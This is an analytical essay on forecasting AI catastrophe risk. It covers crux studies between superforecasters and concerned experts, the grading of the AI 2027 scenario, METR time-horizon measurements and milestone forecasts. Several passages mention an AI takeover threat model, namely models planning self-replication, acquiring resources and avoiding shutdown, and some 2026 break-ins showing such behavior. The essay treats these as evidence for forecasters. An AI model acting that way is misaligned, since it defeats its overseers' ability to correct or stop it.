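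The best question for the median concerned participant was worth about this much, and the best for the median sceptic was worth nearly 10% of an oracle. The sceptics' gains were tiny in absolute terms because their risk estimates were so low to begin with, not because they were stubborn. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%, because their possible future estimates have to average to 0.1%.

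### The crux that closes a twentieth of the gap

The answer to a question can inform two people and still leave their views as far apart as before. The researchers therefore also calculated each question's value of discrimination, which is how much closer, on average, the answer would bring two people's views. The value is negative if the answer would probably drive them further apart.

The best shared crux was whether METR, or a group like it, will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the wild. It was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The researchers work through the numbers for a typical pair they call Blake and Yael.

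| | Probability of a yes | Risk now | Risk after a yes | Risk after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.2% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap between them | | 22.7 points | 30.3 points | 19.2 points |

The geometric mean of their odds gives a combined probability of 22% for a yes. Weighting the outcomes by that probability gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, about one point smaller than it is now. On the researchers' logarithmic scale, the reduction is 5.35%.

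If METR finds the abilities Yael fears, this pair's disagreement would widen. They would converge only if METR finds nothing, because Yael would then have seen years of progress without those abilities. The concerned participants committed to treating a quiet decade as evidence against danger, although people who worry about AI are often accused of being ready to treat one as proof of hidden danger. The commitment is small, since the median concerned participant would lower their estimate of the risk only from 25% to 22.8%.

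A yes answer would raise the median sceptic's estimate of AI risk from 0.1% to 1%, but that sceptic sees only a 1% chance of a yes. The concerned participants disagreed about what a yes would mean. Some thought it would show that dangerous AI was closer, while others would worry a little less because it would mean that people were testing models well enough to catch the problem.

### What would move each camp

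The table gives the median estimates of catastrophe by 2100 after each answer. The medians come from different people, so the figures in a row needn't average to the group's original figure.

| What happens by 2030 | Concerned: yes | Concerned: no | Sceptics: yes | Sceptics: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates of the risk | 6% | 32% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
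| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 28% | 17% | 1% | 0.02% |
| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous abilities | 25% | 23% | 1% | 0.10% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 40% | 19% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 25% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

The concerned group cared most about alignment, which means making an AI's goals match its developers' intentions. If most careful experts accepted a theoretical solution to alignment, the group's median risk estimate would fall to 2%, while the sceptics' wouldn't change. The sceptics wanted demonstrations, such as an AI that swings an election on its own initiative, or progress towards technology that could kill everyone.

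For each camp, the most informative question that would be answered by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the participants were mostly treating such a change as a sign that new evidence had appeared. This is reasonable, but it leaves open what the evidence would be, and if all the superforecasters waited for the others to change their minds, none of them would. This trust also did not extend to the other camp. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would ignore it if those researchers changed their minds, and one explained, "They seem to think very differently to me."

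Near-term economic growth was not a crux for the median person in either group. Many participants saw no clear connection between growth and catastrophe, and many thought 4% growth wouldn't be very surprising because the American economy had grown that fast in the late 1990s without AI.

Participants disagreed about how a much bigger boom would affect the risk of catastrophe. The researchers asked about growth of more than 15% in world output in a single year by 2070. The median concerned participant gave this a 43% chance, and the median sceptic gave it 2%. Ten of the 22 participants thought such a boom would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it less likely, and four saw no effect. The boom would show that AI had become extremely powerful, but also that people had kept enough control to profit from it. Learning whether it happened would therefore do little to settle the argument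 about catastrophe.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups were much closer when the researchers asked about a longer period and a wider range of disasters. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average wellbeing to below 4 out of 10.

| Chance that AI causes at least one of these | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
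| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up exactly. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) concluded from this that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years. People usually read the dispute as one about timing, and the groups did differ enormously on that. Both groups gave AI about a 90% chance of outdoing people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, but the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450.

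Yet much of the agreement already appears in forecasts to 2100. The concerned group's final median was about 170 times the sceptics' for existential catastrophe by that date, 32 times for AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years (32% against 1%), and less than five times for the full list of disasters. The sceptics doubted above all that AI would kill everyone, since some people live in remote places and survivors can rebuild. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary shared the concerned group's view of extremely bad outcomes but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely, and so found the focus on extinction misleading.

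The agreement about the year 3023 is weak evidence about AI, because most research on forecasting skill covers questions that resolve within two years and nobody will be able to score these answers. It is better evidence about the sceptics, who evidently don't regard AI as harmless. One of them wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity calls for the same policies as a 25% chance. This is true of precautions that are easy to take, but much less true of a long halt to AI development.

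### Closed minds, different priors or poor questions?

The numbers don't support the conclusion that both camps hold views no evidence could change. Moving a person from 0.12% to 20% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200 to 1, and the METR finding alone would supply about 10 to 1 for the median sceptic. Two independent findings of that strength would raise the sceptic's estimate to about 11%, and a third would raise it to more than 50%. The researchers asked about each crux separately, so their finding that no single question they tried would settle much doesn't establish that everything people will observe by 2030 would together settle little.

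Small shifts are also normal when researchers work with their opponents. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* covers such projects across the sciences. About 34% of the participants reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported that they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated.

Different priors explain more of the disagreement. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people with identical priors and common knowledge of each other's rationality and current estimates can't disagree. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice. The two groups here plainly had different priors. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has lasted hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group started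 from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but each thought the other was making the extraordinary claim.

Sceptics and concerned participants also differed over how far to trust an argument with many steps. Sceptics said that many things must go wrong before everyone dies, while concerned participants said that many things must go right for people to survive. If there are five such things, each with a 50% chance, the sceptics' approach puts the risk at 3% and the other puts it at 97%. Both calculations are correct, so the dispute is about which outcome requires all five things to happen. Evidence about AI in 2030 will do little to settle that. A better test would be to collect old multi-step arguments about other technologies and count how many of their conclusions came true. Rosenberg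 and colleagues want to find out whether people who trust such arguments are better or worse forecasters.

*Why They Disagree* sorts the premises of the AI debate into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. The METR crux is mainly factual, so two people can accept the finding and still disagree about the causal premise that models with such abilities will destroy humanity.

Poor questions are also partly to blame. Participants had about ten minutes for most of the cruxes and about an hour for only four, and the extra time could reverse an answer. One crux described two AI disasters, the second bigger than the first. After ten minutes, the median concerned participant said such disasters would raise the risk to 37%. When the group spent an hour on the question, the median was 17%, below their starting estimate. Participants may also interpret the same question differently. When asked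 about an AI that resists being shut down, a concerned participant may imagine one defying a government, while a sceptic may imagine a harmless technicality. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post made a similar point about the METR crux, noting that one version of a criterion would be much harder than the others for a model built to run on specialised servers.

Questions that both sides accept can fail to address what they care about. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* describes this problem in a collaboration between proponents of rival theories of consciousness, who can end up testing peripheral matters because they need tests on which every theory makes a prediction.

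The strongest reason to doubt the conditional estimates is that the evidence participants named wasn't always what changed their minds during the project. Concerned participants often predicted that new AI policies would barely change their view of the risk, but some of that group cut their estimates substantially after officials and the public started paying attention.

### Asking experts for better questions

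In a separate project, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to improve the questions. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, asked each for plausible events that would greatly change their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would affect their view.

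The researchers compared 13 of these questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten popular questions. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the experts' were on average nine times as informative. If the two kinds were equally informative, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in 40. One of the best questions was whether, by 2030, AI systems will have taken basic powers away from many people, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. It was 3.6% as informative as an oracle, compared with 0.3% for the best popular question.

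The ninefold advantage is still small in absolute terms, and popular questions are easy to beat because nobody chose them to be informative about extinction. The study had only eight raters, all fairly sceptical about AI risk, so it also can't show that the questions would work on people who are already worried. But it suggests that the earlier result about growth was partly due to wording. A question about revenue from deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, came third in the comparison, so a narrower economic measure can be informative where overall growth isn't.

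### Where the two camps part

In 2025, METR and the institute ran a pilot survey that helps show where the disagreement lies. They asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would triple in speed, so that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. They measured progress by effective compute, which combines extra computing power with better algorithms.

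| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that progress triples in speed | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Chance of each of four extreme events in society | over 18% | under 0.5% |

If AI passed the month-long test, the gap on acceleration would shrink from 12 points to 2.5. This is far better than anything in the 2023 project, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the new ones leave out how likely AI is to pass. Neither group would learn much from a high score on a set of day-long research tasks, because many of them already expected AI to get one by 2027.

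The extreme events included a halving or doubling of world energy use within a year and a disaster on the scale of Covid-19. The groups stayed far apart on these events even when told to assume that progress had become ten times faster. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived and would transform the world. The superforecasters were divided on whether it meant AGI, and expected physical limits and human intervention to hold back the effects. There were only 18 participants, and some of their forecasts differed by several orders of magnitude, so a few different answers could shift the medians. Still, the medians fit the 2023 result. The two camps can agree on evidence about how fast AI will improve, but they disagree about what very capable AI would do to the world.

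### Have any of the cruxes come true?

By late 2026, at least one of the 2023 cruxes appeared to be settled: whether AI would be responsible, by 2030, for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of David Hilbert's unsolved problems or an unsolved Millennium Prize Problem. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The hypothesis is on both lists. The Lean community, which works on a language for computer-checked proofs, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Under the resolution criteria, a panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy decides whether the key pieces of the proof came from prompts to an AI.

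The median sceptic had given this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%. If the panel agrees, the result favors the sceptics as forecasters by 2 to 1, although people usually suspect them of underrating AI. But neither group expected the result to change its estimate of the risk much. The median concerned participant had put the risk of catastrophe at 20% if it happened and 24% if it didn't, and the median sceptic at 0.12% and 0.10%. Both groups already expected very capable AI this century, so a famous proof is weak evidence about whether such AI would cause a catastrophe.

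The METR crux is harder to judge because, although the break-ins of 2026 involved some of the behavior it describes, it resolves yes only if METR or a similar group concludes that models have all three abilities. The median concerned participant gave that a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. A yes would therefore favor the concerned group as forecasters by 25 to 1, while a no would favor the sceptics by only about 1.3 to 1.

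The institute could also use the 2023 answers to test how well the participants predicted their own changes of mind. It could ask the same 22 people for new estimates now and compare them with what they said they would believe if an AI solved one of these problems. A large difference would suggest that people are poor judges of what will change their minds, although other news since 2023 could also explain it.

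## How have dated, numerical forecasts about AI turned out?

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament put 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics to 169 superforecasters and experts. The two camps disagreed about as much afterward as before, but people can now check some of their forecasts, because 38 of the questions had answers by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts.

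On AI, both groups expected progress to be slower than it was. The table gives the probability each had assigned to what actually happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
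| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were independent, they would favor the experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1. But all four came from improvements in the same kind of model, and a single result favors the experts by only about 3 to 1.

Over all 38 questions, the experts' advantage disappears. They had also expected green technology to advance quickly, and it didn't. Their median forecast was that machines would remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. Someone who expects every new technology to arrive early will look farsighted if judged only on AI.

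Individual forecasters easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but they failed to beat two very simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't beat the trend rule either. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. This result is awkward for anyone forecasting transformative AI, which would break the trends. A rule that predicts no change has been right about human extinction every year so far, but it would also predict no extinction in the year one happened.

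### Accuracy and fear of catastrophe

The institute then checked whether participants' short-run accuracy correlated with their estimates of the risks up to 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The accurate forecasters didn't cluster around a low or a high estimate of the risk, and for payoff arguments this matters more than any single hit or miss. Nobody can score a forecast of extinction in time to use it, so people instead trust forecasters with good records on other questions. If those forecasters had clustered, everyone else would have had a reason to move towards their estimate. Because they didn't, a sceptic can't cite the superforecasters' skill as evidence that the danger is tiny, and someone who predicted the Olympiad gold can't cite that as a credential for predicting doom.

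The result doesn't prove that skill is useless on long-run questions. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which left little difference in skill to correlate with anything. With 169 people, a correlation must reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant, and a score based on 38 questions is noisy enough to hide a weak correlation.

A survey by the AI Digest, a group that explains AI trends, also examines this problem, using only questions about AI. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast where AI would be at the end of the year. Most had worked in AI for five years or less. Half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as extinction. Epoch AI analysed the results.

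| | Start | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (1 = human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
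| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasters were much closer on benchmarks than the superforecasters of 2022, though they were forecasting only a year ahead. They did worse on AI's effects in the world. Their starting figure for revenue was out of date, but correcting it to $6.4 billion and tripling it, as many respondents would have done, still gives only about $19 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' biological, chemical and nuclear risks to "high", which it did. They also expected far more public alarm than there was.

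People who expected machines to outdo human workers by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later. As Epoch AI explains, two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who expects full automation to take much longer, disagree in this way, so benchmark scores can't settle their dispute even if both predict them accurately.

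### Sixty percent by 2040

In August and September 2025, *Wave 2* (2025) of the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The median expert gave a 60% chance of this by 2040. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, came 14 months after the survey closed, although the question's formal resolution depends on the Clay Institute.

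Although the event happened before 2040, the experts' 60% forecast should be judged by how much probability they had put on the first 14 months. If they thought the chance was the same every year, 60% by 2040 implies about 6% a year, or roughly 7% by November 2026. If they expected most of the chance to come later, as AI improved, the figure was lower. A rival who had said 50% by that date would have given the event about seven times as much probability as the 7% estimate.

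Other forecasts were further off. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for solving a problem of this kind. Todd, who sits on the panel, had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few people to predict it, in a July 2025 forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

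The panel underestimated AI most dramatically in mathematics, but its forecasts were too low in other areas too. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more than most panelists expected. It had reached 94% by September. The superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and they passed $100 billion in July. Todd thinks only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly. However, he chose which forecasts to compare, and he has argued since March 2025 that AGI could well arrive by 2030. He also reports that most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and so far they have been right.

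In spring 2026 the panel again answered a question from its first survey about how AI's effect on society by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies. The answers use Nate Silver's ten-level scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The gap between the groups roughly halved in nine months because the superforecasters' average rose more. About three-quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their first answer.

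A rise like this is reasonable after a year of surprises. If the panel's averages keep rising in every survey, its members are reacting too little to each piece of news, but one revision isn't enough to tell whether they are.

In the same survey, the experts forecast a time horizon of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, which implied that METR's longest measured figure, then 1.5 hours, would double in about seven months. It doubled in 18 days, when METR published its result for Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had announced that model before the survey opened, so the experts had failed to anticipate the measurement of an advance that had already happened.

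The next such forecast may be harder to judge. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. A forecast of a 40-hour time horizon could be correct without any measurement to confirm it.

### Forecasts of harm

The panel's next survey, in May and June 2026, covered outcomes more directly related to the payoffs of transformative AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years.

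| Catastrophe by | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If it is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which fits the last two rows, but the increase in the first row is more than twelvefold. At most one of the two columns can be tested, because the world will follow only one path to 2030, and a quiet decade would be compatible with either.

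The survey also covered smaller harms, for which forecasts can be checked sooner. The median expert expects Americans to report $25 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI for 2026 if AI progress is slow, and $31 billion if it is rapid. Reported losses roughly doubled from 2022 to 2025, to nearly $21 billion, and extending that trend gives about $27 billion. We would therefore learn little from a figure near $27 billion, but $40 billion would suggest that the experts had underestimated the damage even in their rapid scenario.

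The panel also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This nearly resolved the question, but it rightly didn't count under the criteria because Anthropic had already released the models. Anyone who had given such an intervention a low probability should still have been surprised.

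### A scenario written to be graded

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, presents its forecasts as one continuous story, unlike surveys, which collect separate numbers. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain reaches superintelligence during 2027. The scenario is full of dates and figures so that readers can see where it went wrong.

Astral Codex Ten's launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, said that lead author Daniel Kokotajlo still thought 2027 was the single most likely year for the intelligence explosion, but that his median had moved to 2028. Other authors had later medians. The post suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, which implies about an 80% chance that events would move more slowly. A slower pace is therefore consistent with the authors' forecasts, and only a very large lag would show that those forecasts were wrong.

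The AI Futures Project writes down a detailed scenario, waits, and checks whether events are roughly following it. If they are, the project estimates how fast events are moving compared with the scenario, then stretches or compresses the rest of the scenario to match. Its *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's.

| Prediction for 2025 | Result |
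|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by the middle of the year | 74.5% |
| The leading company earns $18 billion a year | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June | OpenAI was worth that in October |
| Its rivals are three to nine months behind | The top American companies were within about two months of each other |
| AI agents are impressive but unreliable | Broadly right |

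The first prediction was the clearest failure. The best score at the time was 72%, so the prediction implied a gain of 13 points, but the actual gain was 2.5 points.

The overall pace of 65% depends on how the results were combined. The graders averaged within categories first, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The graders preferred categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they consider less important. That reason is sensible, but it would be more convincing if they had fixed the weights in April 2025, before anyone knew how the choice would affect the result.

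In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the pace of progress at 70% to 90% as of August 2026. The increase since February doesn't show that progress sped up by a quarter, because the two gradings covered different predictions. The August grading added new predictions and left out those whose dates had passed, including the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which removed the worst miss. The Chinese government hadn't yet brought the country's AI projects together, as the story said it would by mid-2026. Their largest error was again about public concern, which had barely moved in the survey they had chosen to measure it.

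Forecasters have a lot of room for judgment when they grade their own predictions. AI 2027 predicted that AI companies would update their models "frequently", and a reader pointed out that it never specified how often that was. Its authors admit that some passages described things that were already true when the story came out. The time-horizon prediction scores 104% against the trajectory from their model and 66% against the one on their published graph, which contained an error.

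The AI Futures Project thinks one of its grading choices arguably made its grade unfairly harsh. After the story came out, METR published a trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI than without it. In response, the project lowered its estimate of how much AI had been helping in early 2025. But the grade measured growth from the original, higher estimate, so AI's contribution seemed to have hardly grown by the end of 2025. A grader with no stake in the answer, working from rules written before publication, could have settled such questions without readers having to trust the project to be neither too lenient nor too harsh on itself.

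### The model behind the dates

The story's dates came partly from a model that extended the trend in time horizons, and outside critics have focused on its assumption that the trend would speed up. To see the problem in a simplified version, suppose the time horizon doubles in four months and superhuman programming requires a horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours.

| Time horizon today | Months needed if every doubling takes four months | Months needed if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
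|---|---|---|
| One hour | 44 | 27 |
| One minute | 67 | 33 |

In the last column, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, so an AI sixty times weaker would reach the goal only six months later. The date depends almost entirely on the assumed 10% and very little on the measured abilities of present models.

The project's own forecasters also disagreed. The forecasting company FutureSearch (2025), which co-wrote the timeline forecast, expected superhuman programmers to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected.

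By August 2026 Lifland and his co-authors agreed that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses". They didn't know what time horizon would be enough, or even whether any finite one would be. They added two other methods, one based on revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers, and all three gave similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same three people chose the inputs for each method. Their median forecasts for when an AI would be so good at programming that a company would rather lose its human programmers than the AI ranged from November 2027 (Kokotajlo) to January 2030 (Lifland).

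Kokotajlo's forecast dates for AGI have moved both later and earlier. His median was 2027 in January 2025, 2028 by February, and the end of 2029 by August, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. During 2026 his dates became earlier again. These changes are consistent with honest revision, but they also mean that some version of the forecast will look good in hindsight whatever happens, so readers should score every version, not just the best one.

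In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, based on METR's report on Anthropic, that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance, and they acknowledged that the model had been wrong. They also calculated that AI's contribution was five months ahead of the story, although in August they had judged events as a whole to be running behind it. Both can be true because they measure different things, which is why a single figure for the pace of AI is of little use.

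They now think AI will probably become able to replace a company's whole research staff in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually everything by the end of that year. In one method, they keep the old model, discard every simulated run that doesn't match the 1.7, and take a date from the rest, which are fewer than one in 25. If the model was wrong about how progress works, the remaining runs may match the 1.7 for the wrong reasons, and then their later dates mean little. The simpler extrapolations, which give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, deserve more weight.

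Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then changed his mind about what follows from them. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) notes that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments. If computing power for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, it could speed up progress by a factor of 1.24 without any help from AI.

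He also doubts the staff surveys that some people, including him, had used to explain the acceleration. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, they typically answered that they would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep the latest AI instead of an older model. He estimates that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. The comparison is imperfect because the two companies may differ, but people are less likely to answer carelessly when asked what they would sacrifice than when asked how productive they feel.

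His most important objection is about the last step. People who expect superintelligence to take decades mostly don't dispute that AI will automate AI research. They think an AI that excels at research will still lack data and experience in other fields. METR measured how fast AI research is going, so its report provides no evidence about whether they are right.

### Ten tasks for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, used a simpler design. In January 2026, Cotra named two tasks in each of five kinds of activity, one that AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. Cotra scored them in a post on Planned Obsolescence (2026) on 13 August, more than four months before the year ended.

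| Activity | 80% task | Verdict | 20% task | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not yet |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not yet |
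| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text adventure as good as an admired one | Not yet |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

If the probabilities were right, about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones should be done by the end of December. By mid-August, three tasks were done or probably done and one was arguable, so AI was a little ahead of schedule. Cotra estimated that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted. Ten forecasts are too few to show much more than that. Even if the probabilities were perfect and the tasks independent, there would be about a one-in-four chance that three or fewer of the five easier tasks would be done by the deadline.

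The wording of the forecasts caused more trouble than the probabilities. AI had proved more than a dozen open mathematical results, but several people told Cotra that it couldn't have explained them well enough to write the paper. Cotra had been thinking about the mathematics, so she considered the forecast beaten in spirit. Two AI models, Claude Fable and GPT Sol, did much of the checking, and they gave different answers on whether an AI had organised a birthday party. Fable's answer was that one probably had, without anybody reporting it. Cotra sided with Sol, whose answer required evidence.

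In January Cotra had also given probabilities for much more extreme events in 2026, including 10% for the nearly complete automation of AI research, 5% for AI that outdoes top human experts and 0.5% for a permanent loss of human control. In August Cotra declined to raise these probabilities just because the easier milestones had come early. One reason was that the ten tasks had been chosen partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks suit AI unusually well.

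A calculation supports this caution. Suppose early success on the ten tasks was 90% likely if AI was about to outdo top experts, and 60% likely if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, which raises a 5% probability only to about 7%. But more than half the year had passed without the event. If its chance had been spread evenly over 2026, the elapsed time alone would cut the 5% to about 2%, and the early success would bring it back to about 3%. Someone who thought the event was most likely in the last months of the year would cut the 5% by less, but would still have no reason to raise it by half just because the milestones had come 50% faster.

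Cotra's more alarming extrapolation in November was based on METR's evidence about the speed of AI research, which is far more directly relevant to an intelligence explosion than a video game is.

### From milestones to payoffs

A forecaster who predicts benchmark scores well has shown that they understand how fast AI improves, but people who agree about that can still disagree about what very capable AI would do to the world. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suggests comparing their views by asking a more physical question. If AI in 2028 could do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who develop batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft, how many years of progress, at the old speed, would those fields make in each calendar year? Someone who answers two and someone who answers fifty could have made the same forecasts on every question in this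 section so far and earned the same scores.

*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert on the panel puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 2%, and at 5% if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid. Learning for certain that progress had been rapid would therefore multiply this expert's estimate by two and a half. A good year on benchmarks is much weaker evidence, so it should raise the estimate by only a fraction of a percentage point or so, and a bad year should lower it by a similar amount.

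Forecasts closer to the payoff deserve more attention. Revenue is closer than a benchmark score because customers pay only for what they find useful. It is also the measure that the AI Digest's respondents most clearly underestimated. The $30.4 billion in revenue that surprised them supports the claim that AI is quickly becoming useful, but it was only about a thousandth of US output, still a long way from an economy that grows by 30% a year.

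AI systems may soon let researchers study the gap between near and distant questions directly. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that these systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. Researchers do not yet know how the systems' accuracy falls as the questions become less ordinary. The Forecasting Research Institute already publishes AI systems' estimates of catastrophic risks. Those estimates have the same weakness as the superforecasters' did, but AI systems can answer thousands of questions for little money. Researchers could have them forecast routine and unprecedented events one, three and five years ahead, and measure how fast their accuracy declines as the questions become more distant and less familiar.

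The tournament's next large set of answers is due in 2030. One question is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A yes would therefore favor the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favor the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1.

Kokotajlo and Erdil have offered a sharper test. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November 2026 conversation hosted by Patel (2026), Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. If it happens, the result will favor Kokotajlo's forecast by at least 2.5 to 1, and if it doesn't, it will favor Erdil's by at least 1.6 to 1. For 2027, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.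 Either could be wrong within 13 months of the conversation. They agree that even a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion is high enough for society to need a plan now.
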